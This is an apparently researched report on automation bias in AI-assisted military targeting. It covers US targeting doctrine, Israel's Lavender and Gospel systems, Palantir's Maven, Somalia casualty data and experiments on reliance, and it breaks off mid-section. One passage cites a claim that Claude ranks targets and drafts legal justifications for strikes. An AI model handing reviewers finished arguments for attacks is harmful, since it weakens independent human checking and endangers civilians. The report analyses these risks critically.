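# Automation bias when AI systems nominate targets to intelligence analysts

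## What is a machine-nominated target, and what is automation bias?

A target nomination is a proposal, not yet approved, to consider a person, place or object for attack. A machine-nominated target is one that software has proposed. Several armed forces now use software that searches satellite images, intercepted communications and other intelligence for possible targets. An intelligence analyst using such software sees a site on a screen with its coordinates, a label such as "weapons store" and a rank among the day's other sites. The analyst can open the evidence for the label, ask for more, reject the site or pass it on. Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants, instead of doing one's own checking.

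Software of this kind is a decision-support system, which gathers data and recommends options that a human can accept or reject. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence and prepares targets. According to the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, whose findings GZERO Media (2026) relays, Maven takes in more than 179 data feeds and could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes a 20-person team in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps using Maven to do targeting work that took 2,000 people in 2003.

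US commanders respond to worries about this pace by pointing to human control over the final decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led US forces in the 2026 war with Iran, wrote that March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Manson is concerned that the ability to verify or cross-check is eroding earlier in the process. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses before Congress in September 2026 also doubted that human approval is enough to ensure control. Cooper and the critics could both be right, because a commander approves the list of targets but relies for most information about each one on a file that other people have filled in and checked.

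### Where the checks fall in the targeting cycle

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides targeting into six phases. The commander sets objectives and guidance, staff develop and prioritise targets, staff work out which weapons or other means would suit each target, the commander decides and assigns forces, units plan and carry out the attack, and a final phase assesses the result. This edition is no longer current. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), relaying Bloomberg's account of internal documents, reports that the Pentagon approved a new version in April 2026 that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets. The older texts show in detail how the United States divided up the checking before then.

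Most of it falls in the second phase. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) break the work into eight steps.

| Step | What happens | What intelligence analysts do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Target development nomination | A command, service or agency proposes something for study | Often make the proposal |
| 2. Review | The command checks that the file meets the standard, and returns it with reasons if it does not | Build the file: identity, location, function, sources, civilian objects nearby |
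| 3. Vetting | Intelligence agencies assess how accurate the supporting intelligence is | Carry out the step |
| 4. Validation | A designated authority, typically the operations director, decides whether the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, after a legal adviser's recommendation | Supply the file; in some commands the intelligence directorate runs the step |
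| 5. Listing | The target goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list with conditions attached | Usually manage the lists |
| 6. Nomination for attack | Commands pick targets from those lists | Supply and update the file |
| 7. Prioritisation | A board merges and ranks the picks for the commander's approval | Advise |
| 8. Maintenance | Staff keep each entry up to date | Watch for changes |

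"Nomination" appears twice in this scheme, and a machine's proposal belongs at step 1, long before anyone selects the target for attack. "Validation" also has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary use, where it covers checking both that a nominated target is what the record says it is and that the law permits an attack on it. The Joint Chiefs call the factual check vetting and the legal check validation, so it is mainly intelligence analysts who judge whether the label is true.

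The 2016 instruction includes a sample file on an invented shipping company that serves as a front for terrorists. In the sample, the Central Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency concur, and the National Security Agency abstains. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles maps and imagery, concurs but comments that an "unidentified area" on a graphic from July 2008 should read "recreation area" and be included in the collateral damage considerations. The votes are dated April 2012, so the reviewer in this example had gone back to a graphic almost four years old and noticed a place where civilians might gather.

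Commanders can skip vetting. In 2016 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that "the importance of vetting cannot be overstated" and advised against forgoing it. In the 2018 joint publication, they called it optional and warned that vetting every target would strain the agencies and divert effort from high-risk cases. They reserved it for targets that a commander thinks are easy to mischaracterise or likely to have both civilian and military uses. This is a sensible way to ration experts, but it relies on somebody noticing that a case is doubtful, and people have little reason to doubt a label that appears on a screen without any sign of uncertainty.

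The no-strike list is separate from all the target lists and contains places that the law of war or the rules of engagement protect, such as hospitals, schools, embassies and religious sites. A protected place can become a lawful target if an enemy uses it for military purposes. The list works only if someone has entered the place under its current function, and software that checks nominations against the list has the same gaps.

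Outdated intelligence is a separate hazard. Each joint force sets a limit on how old the intelligence behind a listed target may be. A target that passes the limit comes off the list and should go through vetting and validation again before it returns. For targets within the limit, the 2016 instruction calls for new vetting only when someone has observed a significant change in what the target does. Target graphics in deliberate planning need revalidation only every five years, unless other rules or operational needs require it sooner. In a crisis, staff are to revalidate the relevant graphics as quickly as possible before operations begin.

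In later phases, trained staff estimate the likely harm to civilians, and the commander approves, rejects or amends the prioritised list. Cases above a set threshold of expected collateral damage go to the Secretary of Defense or the President. During execution, forces must positively identify the target and confirm its location. For targets that turn up during the current day's operations, staff use a compressed sequence called dynamic targeting: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The same general standards of diligence apply, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that these targets may have less detailed files. When the 2016 instruction became public, *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) highlighted its bold-type warning that a lapse in target development can have "negative strategic repercussions" for the United States and its allies.

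### Errors of commission, errors of omission and algorithm aversion

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) points out that people may favour a system's output even when other information contradicts it. The resulting mistakes take two forms, which *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) adopts from earlier research on automation.

An error of commission is acting on wrong advice from a machine. Suppose software labels a building a weapons store because trucks stop there at night. The file also holds a recent photograph of a bakery sign and a flour delivery. The analyst reads the label and passes the site on as a weapons store without opening the photograph.

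An analyst makes an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine raised no alert. Suppose a military compound has been on a target list for years and a clinic has since opened in one corner. Nobody has added the clinic to the no-strike list, so the software gives no warning. New imagery would show ambulances at the gate, but the analyst treats the lack of a warning as clearance and never looks. These errors are probably harder for an inquiry to find because there is no wrong recommendation on file.

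Algorithm aversion is rejecting machine advice that is better than one's own judgement. In 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, acted on their own mistaken judgement instead.

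The *Vincennes* case complicates the search for remedies. A measure that only makes analysts more suspicious of software will lead them to approve fewer bad nominations, but they may also override more good warnings. Wrongly rejecting a proposed attack usually means missing a military target, whereas wrongly rejecting output that is a reason to hold fire, as it was here, can kill civilians. Strong automation bias rules out aversion to the machine, but an analyst can be free of both, so curing one need not cause the other.

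### When following the machine is reasonable

Deferring to a machine is a bias only when an analyst relies on it more than its reliability warrants. In a hypothetical case, a system is right on 90 of every 100 sites it nominates, and an analyst reading the same material alone would be right on 80. An analyst with nothing else to go on does better by accepting every nomination, which produces 10 mistakes, than by relying on their own reading, which produces 20.

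Suppose analysts also have a fresh photograph of each site. Each photograph takes ten minutes to study, and together they would expose 6 of the 10 mistakes. An analyst who skips the photographs because the machine has already nominated the site shows automation bias. An analyst who skips them because the commander has allowed only two minutes a site misses the same 6 mistakes, but the cause is time pressure, which needs a different remedy.

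An average can also mislead. The system's 90 per cent could come from 95 per cent on radar sites, which make up six-sevenths of its nominations, and 60 per cent on buildings that have changed use. An analyst who has seen only the overall figure cannot tell that the system deserves far less trust on these buildings than on radar sites.

The rarity of real targets matters even more. Suppose a city has 10,000 buildings, of which 100 have a military use. A detector finds 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 9,900, which makes 495 false alarms. Of the 585 flagged buildings, 90 are military, or about 15 per cent. An analyst told that the detector "catches 90 per cent" may assume that each flagged building is 90 per cent likely to be military, which is about six times the actual likelihood.

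A high acceptance rate therefore does not prove automation bias. Analysts who approve 95 per cent of nominations may be doing their job well if 95 per cent are correct. Diagnosing the bias requires knowing how reliable the system is on that type of target, what other evidence the analyst had, and what the analyst would have concluded without the machine. Experimenters can measure the last of these. In the 2026 study, Kahn and colleagues had participants identify a target first, gave them advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and then let them reconsider. At a targeting workstation, an analyst who sees the label before the image has no first judgement on record to compare with the final one.

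### Bad data, accepted error and confirmation bias

A wrong nomination can come from a wrong record. If a database still lists a converted building as a barracks, software that reads the database correctly will nominate a barracks, and an analyst who checks the same database will find agreement. That agreement doesn't confirm the nomination, because both readings come from one entry. Only independent evidence, from a different record or sensor, could expose the mistake. If no such evidence existed and the record had been reliable in the past, the fault lies with the data. If newer imagery was available and the analyst didn't check it because the system's output seemed certain, both bad data and automation bias contributed. This distinction became a practical one in February 2026 with the US strike on a school at Minab in Iran, which Orenstein (2026) analyses as an intelligence failure in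 *When Intelligence Fails*. American databases still listed the site as military, officials told Bloomberg, while commercial satellite images from 2018 showed playground markings.

Deliberately accepting a known error rate is also different from automation bias. A commander may decide that a system that is right nine times in ten is good enough for some class of target, and order staff to act on its output. The dispute over Lavender, an Israeli system for searching databases of suspected combatants in Gaza, is partly about whether this happened. Early reports described operators with only seconds to approve a strike. Kahn and colleagues consider that account likely incorrect, citing a 2024 report by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, and instead attribute the pattern to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted. If they are right, the operators were following policy, and training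 them to be more sceptical would have changed little. The questions would then be whether the commanders had sound evidence for the error rate and whether the law allowed them to accept it.

Policy and bias can be hard to separate in practice because an organisation can write overreliance into its procedures. A summary from CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, compares the US Army's Patriot missile system with the Navy's Aegis and concludes that choices in doctrine, training and certification can embed automation bias. An outsider may think an operator who follows such rules exactly is careless, even if a superior sees the operator as compliant.

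Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. It can occur without a machine, as when an analyst convinced that a district shelters fighters reads every van there as a supply run. Automation bias occurs earlier, when a person adopts a belief from a machine with too little checking. A machine label can lead to both if an analyst accepts "weapons store" without checking it, then treats the trucks, guards and closed shutters as evidence that the label is correct.

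Structured analytic techniques are written, step-by-step procedures meant to expose an analyst's assumptions and alternatives to scrutiny. Intelligence services widely adopted them after the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, when inquiries faulted analysts for not testing their assumptions.

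## How do the reported systems nominate targets, and how much checking do analysts do?

Whether analysts need such a procedure depends on how they already handle nominations from software. Journalists and researchers have described three systems in enough detail to attempt an answer. Israel has used Lavender to nominate people in Gaza and the Gospel to nominate buildings and other sites, and the United States uses the Maven Smart System. Few people with first-hand knowledge speak on the record. In Israel it is a crime to describe military technology without government approval, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI. Claims about how long analysts spend on a nomination therefore come mostly from anonymous officers, and the Israeli military disputes their accounts.

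### Lavender

Lavender scores residents of Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group such as Hamas. Fortune (2024) reports that the scores ran from 1 to 100 and covered almost everyone in the territory. According to a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, factors that could raise a person's score included sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changing address or phone number, and appearing in Hamas files. Officers set a threshold, and anyone who scores above it can become a target, according to the reports that Human Rights Watch (2024) reviewed.

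Human Rights Watch also examined a February 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, about a tool for "finding new terrorists". The organisation believes this was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The tool uses positive unlabelled learning, in which engineers start with a list of people the military already suspects and leave everyone else in the data unlabelled. The algorithm identifies features the suspects share, then searches the rest of the population for people who also have them.

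The output is hard to check because the data contain no confirmed civilians, so engineers cannot count false alarms unless somebody investigates a sample of the flagged people by other means. Mistakes in the starting list also affect whom the system flags. Fortune reports that the training data included some civil defence workers. If so, the ordinary habits of rescue crews could have counted as signs of militancy. Changes of address probably also became a poor signal once the war began, because a great many civilians were moving after Israel ordered more than a million people on 13 October 2023 to leave northern Gaza within 24 hours. It is not public whether engineers adjusted the scores.

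*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) gives the first detailed account of how officers used the Lavender system. It draws on six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI-generated targets during the war and spoke to +972, an Israeli-Palestinian magazine, and its partner Local Call. They said that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks. Officers did not have to examine why the system had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. One source described humans as a "rubber stamp" and reported normally spending about 20 seconds on each target, enough to make sure that it was a man. The officers also said the army knew that the system made errors in about 10 per cent of cases. If that rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

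The Israeli military rejects this account. In a reply quoted in *Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024), it called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and denied that the database is a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack. According to a text in the AI Incident Database, it also said that under its rules "analysts must conduct independent examinations" of each identification. Elliott, a war crimes researcher, points out that the military did not explicitly deny the 20-second figure. He suggests that both sides may be describing something real, with the military describing the system's design and the official rules, and the officers describing what happened under pressure. Cox, a former military lawyer, objected in a published comment that unnamed sources may be biased or poorly informed, and that Elliott had given their claims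 far too much credit.

The Post's later investigation contains evidence for both sides. Its sources said that vetting a nomination from Lavender or the Gospel took from three minutes to five hours. Before the war, the military required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to support a Lavender prediction. It cut this to one at the outset of the war. One soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction. Another person said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target was male.

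Kahn and colleagues cite this article for their view that commanders' policy, rather than hasty review, explains how officers used Lavender. The article supports them only in part. Three minutes is nine times as long as 20 seconds, and five hours is a serious review, but one of the article's own sources also describes checking only that the target was male. The 20-second review seems to be real but at the short end of a wide range, and nobody has shown how many nominations were reviewed about that quickly.

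The two accounts differ less on the role of commanders than they first appear to. The officers Abraham interviewed also said that commanders gave sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. Even if the officers who followed that policy were not biased, the commanders may have been, if they gave the approval because they trusted the 90 per cent figure more than the evidence for it justified. No public document shows how they reached the decision.

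### How the threshold changes the share of correct nominations

A claim that a system is "90 per cent accurate" can mean that it finds 90 per cent of the fighters or that 90 per cent of the people it flags are fighters. The two figures can differ widely, as they did for the 10,000 buildings earlier. In a hypothetical territory of a million adults, 30,000 are fighters. The software detects 90 per cent of the fighters (27,000 people) and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 970,000 adults (9,700 people). About 74 per cent of its 36,700 nominations are therefore correct.

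At the same detection rate, 90 per cent of the nominations would be correct only if the software wrongly flagged no more than 3,000 civilians, or about 3 in every 1,000. Whoever sets the threshold controls the balance between detections and wrongly flagged civilians. The table uses the same invented population and adds a looser and a stricter threshold.

| Threshold | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Share of nominations that are correct |
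|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter: 70% of fighters, 0.2% of others | 21,000 | 1,940 | 92% |
| Middle: 90% of fighters, 1% of others | 27,000 | 9,700 | 74% |
| Looser: 95% of fighters, 3% of others | 28,500 | 29,100 | 49% |

Moving from the middle setting to the looser one adds 1,500 fighters and 19,400 people who are not fighters. An analyst might notice only that the queue had grown. If that analyst had learned at the stricter setting that the system was nearly always right, the same trust would now be badly misplaced. Something like this may have happened in Gaza. Elliott reports that the newspapers' sources claimed Unit 8200 widened Lavender's search parameters during the first weeks of the war, though the parameters are secret.

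### The Gospel

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, nominates places. According to the investigation in the NZ Herald, it combines estimates from hundreds of smaller algorithms. These search intercepted communications, satellite images and social networks, which the military keeps in a common store called "the pool". The Gospel then outputs coordinates for a tunnel, rocket or other target. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide digging, and a former officer said it did a week's work in 30 minutes. An intelligence analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the target bank, the military's list of sites and people it may attack.

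Some of the categories raise legal questions that better checking would not settle. Human Rights Watch, relying on media reports, lists military sites, underground sites such as tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets". Power targets are civilian structures that the military attacks, according to current and former intelligence analysts, to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas. An analyst can confirm beyond doubt that a building is the tower block described in the file without establishing whether the law allows an attack on it.

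Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli army, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year, and that the machine produced 100 a day. A former intelligence officer, quoted in an earlier +972 report that The Conversation cites, called the result a "mass assassination factory". On 2 November 2023 the military announced that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. By mid-December Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets in total, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), though software did not nominate all of them.

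Given the reported staffing, this volume of targets does not by itself explain a 20-second check. The Post's sources said that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock in the early days. If only 100 of them vetted targets, for eight hours a day, they would have had 20,800 hours over the 26 days to 2 November, or about an hour and three-quarters for each of the 12,000 targets. Adding all 37,000 names from Lavender's list lowers the average to about 25 minutes. These assumptions are rough, and analysts may have had much less time on some days, but a 20-second check fits better with the claim that somebody in charge decided how much checking was enough.

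Elliott calculates from the Israeli air force's announcements that it struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and guesses that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty for targeting at once. That would leave about 17 minutes of a lawyer's time per target, which Elliott thinks is too little for diligent review. Cox replied that not every file needs a lawyer, and Elliott concedes that some of the targets were probably known Hamas sites that the military had validated before the war. The Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan say that lawyers and more senior intelligence officers examine the machine's recommendations in a "target room", and Mimran adds that they send some back. Neither has given a rejection rate, which would be better evidence of how much checking takes place.

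Analysts could click through to see the information behind a prediction, but the reports that reached senior commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. "Everything was treated as the same", a former senior official told the Post. Commanders therefore could not deliberately weigh the two differently, which may matter more than how long analysts spent checking each target. The unit had reason to mark which findings came from machines, because an internal audit had found one of its language-processing tools less accurate than a human officer would have been.

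The Israeli military says that an officer must sign off on every recommendation and that the tools have, if anything, reduced harm to civilians and made the human-led process more accurate. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, concludes instead that the military has used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Neither the military nor RUSI has published an error rate for the Gospel.

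### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that trained computer-vision algorithms on drone footage and other imagery to detect objects such as vehicles. The Maven Smart System is the Palantir platform that displays those detections alongside satellite, radar and intercept data. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how the platform can suggest possible targets, rank them and recommend munitions. Staff then plan a strike by clicking and dragging in the same program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes.

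In at least one known case, a detection by Maven's software led to an attack. In 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. According to Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, the software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A passenger named Barakat lost an arm, and two of his friends died. He says they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. The software had correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, the fatal mistake was in judging whether that vehicle was a threat, and no public record shows who considered this or for how long.

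The published accuracy figures are for the first of these tasks, recognising objects. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg reported in 2024, Maven was roughly 60 per cent accurate, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Air Force Times was still relying on these figures in March 2026, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a newer comparison. The software has very likely improved since, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

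At the 2024 rates, an analyst who copied Maven's label for 100 objects would make about 40 mistakes, and one who ignored the labels would make about 16. Judged on accuracy alone, deferring to the software would have been a clear case of automation bias. But Maven can search far more imagery than any analyst could, so a sensible division of labour would have it find candidates and a human identify them. Performance also depends on how visible the targets are. Ihor Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone maker, told the paper that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. Iran's fixed bases are much easier to see.

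A confidence score may give an analyst little help. In 2021 a US Air Force general described an experimental targeting system, separate from Maven, that was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 per cent confidence. He blamed the training data. An analyst who saw only the confidence score would have had good reason to trust a system that was usually wrong.

Using Maven, 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps matched the output of a 2003 cell of more than 2,000. Kahn and colleagues add that the corps cut the time needed for targeting by a factor of 100, and they describe its performance as comparable to that of the earlier cell. These comparisons cover labour and speed, but not how many wrong nominations each group caught. Manson gives a figure of 5,000 targets a day. Nobody has reported a team of 20 examining that many, but if one did, with each member working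 a 12-hour shift, each target would get less than three minutes of one person's attention.

In the war with Iran, US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about 42 an hour, slightly above Israel's rate in the first days in Gaza. Air Force Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that Maven generated hundreds of the coordinates. A commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), cites Reuters for the claim that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in the war. "Supported" could mean that Maven proposed the site, or only that it helped assign an aircraft to a site that analysts had chosen years before.

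Many of the Iranian targets were of that older kind. Former officials told Albergotti that US Central Command keeps a list built up over decades, which military lawyers scrutinise, and that human reviewers recheck each planned target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. How long a reviewer spends on each target in that period is unknown. If reviewers notice something odd, they can ask for computer vision to compare old and new satellite images, so software checks the humans' work only after a human has become suspicious. Officials told The New York Times (2026), in its reporting on the Minab strike, that Central Command officers are responsible for checking what other agencies send them but sometimes fail to do so in the opening days of a war. Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, sees a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review" as people come to rely on machine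 outputs.

Accounts differ on what Claude, Anthropic's large language model, does inside Maven. The New York Times reports that it does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti describes a narrower job, scanning and summarising documents. Air Force Times states, without naming a source, that Claude ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. If that last claim is right, it matters for automation bias because a lawyer would begin the review with a finished argument for the attack. A summary can also mislead if it leaves out evidence that casts doubt on the target.

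### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's November 2026 study for Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, comes closest to testing whether people on the ground were safer, which accuracy rates and staffing figures do not measure. The Intercept published it as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). According to Manson, Maven reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. The study compares alleged US strikes in the two years before and the two years after that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures.

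| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Deaths per strike (calculated from the first two rows) | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the greater number of strikes and 19 to a higher toll per strike. The higher toll is less certain, because one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine and one in five of 153 is about 31. With numbers this small, the difference in rates could be chance.

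The larger difficulty is that the rules for strikes changed at almost the same time. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, who then commanded US special operations in Africa, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for targeting someone "changed dramatically". The administration also let lower-ranking officers in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. The looser rules began nine months before Maven arrived, so the strict rules applied only in the early part of the "before" period. Deaths would probably have risen between the two periods even without Maven.

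Shabibi acknowledges that the study is limited because the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so some of the 153 may have had nothing to do with it. To isolate the effect of AI, a researcher would need to know which strikes used the software and compare them with similar strikes, under the same rules, that did not. Without that comparison, the study supports its claim that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm in Somalia, but it doesn't establish whether AI increased it. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but its statement included no figures.

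Analysts had reason to check the early models closely. Manson writes that the models' detection accuracy was below 30 per cent in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 per cent. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had first trained the algorithms on footage from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. The remark suggests loose supervision, but the strike data do not show what analysts did with the software's detections.

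### When a second check adds nothing

Armed forces often answer concerns about rushed review by pointing to the number of people who look at a target. How much this helps depends on what those people look at. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 nominations contain 50 errors. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the errors finds 40 and leaves 10. A second reviewer with the same success rate finds 8 of those and leaves 2.

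That result assumes that the checks are independent, so that an error the first reviewer missed is no harder than any other for the second reviewer to find. If all 10 remaining errors came from a faulty database, a second reviewer who consults the same database will miss them all. If 5 came from the database and 5 from inattention, the second reviewer catches 4 of the errors caused by inattention, and 6 errors remain. Further reviewers using the same database could catch the last error caused by inattention, but none of the 5 from the database.

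Several of the checks reported in Gaza overlap. Lavender used phone data to score people, and the military located them with Where's Daddy?, a tool that tracks mobile phones. Human Rights Watch warns that people in a war often change phones or numbers. If a militant's phone passes to a cousin, the suspicion and the location both follow the phone, so the second system seems to confirm the first. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, says more generally that militaries chain such algorithms together and that the flaws of one feed into the next.

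Other checks were independent but did little to test whether the nomination was correct. One soldier told the Post that the military used facial recognition to compare real-time photographs of people in their homes with pictures of Hamas members in the Lavender database, and that the matches seemed accurate. A match shows that the man in the house is the man in the file, but not that he is still an active member of Hamas, and the same source said this worried some soldiers. Confirming that a target is male is an even weaker check. If nearly everyone on the list is a man, including those listed by mistake, it will catch almost none of the errors, however long an analyst spends on it.

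The old Israeli rule requiring two independent sources addressed this problem directly, as does the American expectation that officers compare an ageing database entry with recent imagery. Both checks take time and are easy to drop when a war begins. Neither Israel nor the United States has published the share of wrong nominations that its analysts catch, so no real figure is available to replace the invented 80 per cent.

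## How often do people follow wrong machine advice, and what makes them do it more?

Unlike analysts at a targeting workstation, researchers in a laboratory know which recommendations are wrong, so they can count how often people accept them. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1990s, mostly with students and members of the public and more recently with military cadets. People followed about one wrong recommendation in twelve in some experiments and about two in three in others, partly because the tasks differed and partly because researchers counted different things.

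### Two rates of reliance

Two rates show how well a person uses advice. The first is how often they adopt wrong advice, and a high rate is a sign of automation bias. The second is how often they reject right advice, and a high rate is a sign of algorithm aversion. Ideally, researchers calculate both only from cases where the advice contradicts the person's own first answer, because otherwise there is nothing to adopt or reject.

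Many experiments instead report a switching rate, the share of cases in which people changed their answer after hearing the advice. This can hide large differences. Suppose two analysts each receive 100 recommendations, 50 right and 50 wrong, that contradict their first answers on a two-way choice such as friend or enemy.

| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Switches after wrong advice | 5 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
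| Switches after right advice | 35 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Switching rate | 40% | 40% |
| Adopts wrong advice | 10% | 40% |
| Rejects right advice | 30% | 60% |
| Correct answers before advice | 50 | 50 |
| Correct answers after advice | 80 | 50 |

Analysts A and B both switch 40 times, but A gains a great deal from the advice and B gains nothing. If *w* is the share of contradicting advice that is wrong, *a* the rate of adopting wrong advice and *r* the rate of rejecting right advice, the switching rate is *wa* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *r*). Many combinations of *a* and *r* give the same switching rate.

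Some researchers also calculate the switching rate over all advice, including advice that agrees with the first answer. When there are two options, advice that is right or wrong at random contradicts people half the time, however skilled they are. People almost never change an answer that the advice supports, so a switching rate of 23 per cent over all this advice means that they switched in about 46 per cent of disagreements.

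### The founding experiments

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea of automation bias in the 1990s, with airline cockpits in mind. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested students on a simulated flight task. Some students watched the gauges unaided. Others also had a computer that monitored the same systems and told them what to do. These students knew the computer was very reliable but not perfect. The gauges were always right.

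When the computer failed to raise an alert, students using it missed about 41 per cent of the events, while students without it missed about 3 per cent of the same events. Students followed the computer's instructions about 65 per cent of the time when the gauges contradicted it. They could have avoided both kinds of error by looking at the gauges.

These results are more than 25 years old and come from students who used a simple alarm system with nothing at stake. They remain useful because they cover errors of omission, in which people overlook something when the software raises no alert. The newer military-style experiments can't measure these errors because participants either receive a recommendation or have no chance to revise their answer.

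### Identifying aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest of the military-style experiments, with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, using a guide to features such as tail shape. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds.

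After each answer, most participants saw a recommendation and could keep or change what they had said. The recommendation came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and the text described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, whatever the description. In about one round in nine, participants got no advice and could not change their answer.

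People switched answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The main analysis does not separate switches to a right answer from switches to a wrong one, so it shows how easily advice moved people but not how often it misled them. An appendix does separate them, and it shows that among people who had done poorly during practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from around 50 per cent for those with the least background in AI to nearly 70 per cent for those with the most. Knowing about AI may therefore help people choose which advice to take, besides affecting how much they take.

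In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched after advice of any kind | 14% | 23% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, easier rounds (modelled) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
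| The same, among people whose first answer was right (rough estimate) | 11% | 35% |

The paper's text also gives lower switching rates, 6.5 per cent for cadets and 11.6 per cent for the public, without explaining how they relate to the 14 and 23 per cent in its summary tables. In both sets of figures, cadets switched a little more than half as often as the public.

The third row is the most informative published result. It covers only wrong advice from the AI, in rounds where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. The statistical model adjusts for practice score, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public, so the two do not overlap.

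Even these rates understate how persuasive the wrong advice was, because they appear to include rounds in which the participant's first answer was already wrong and matched the advice. If first answers were about as accurate as during practice, cadets were right at first in 77 per cent of the rounds and the public in 52 per cent. Dividing the modelled rates by these shares gives the estimates in the last row.

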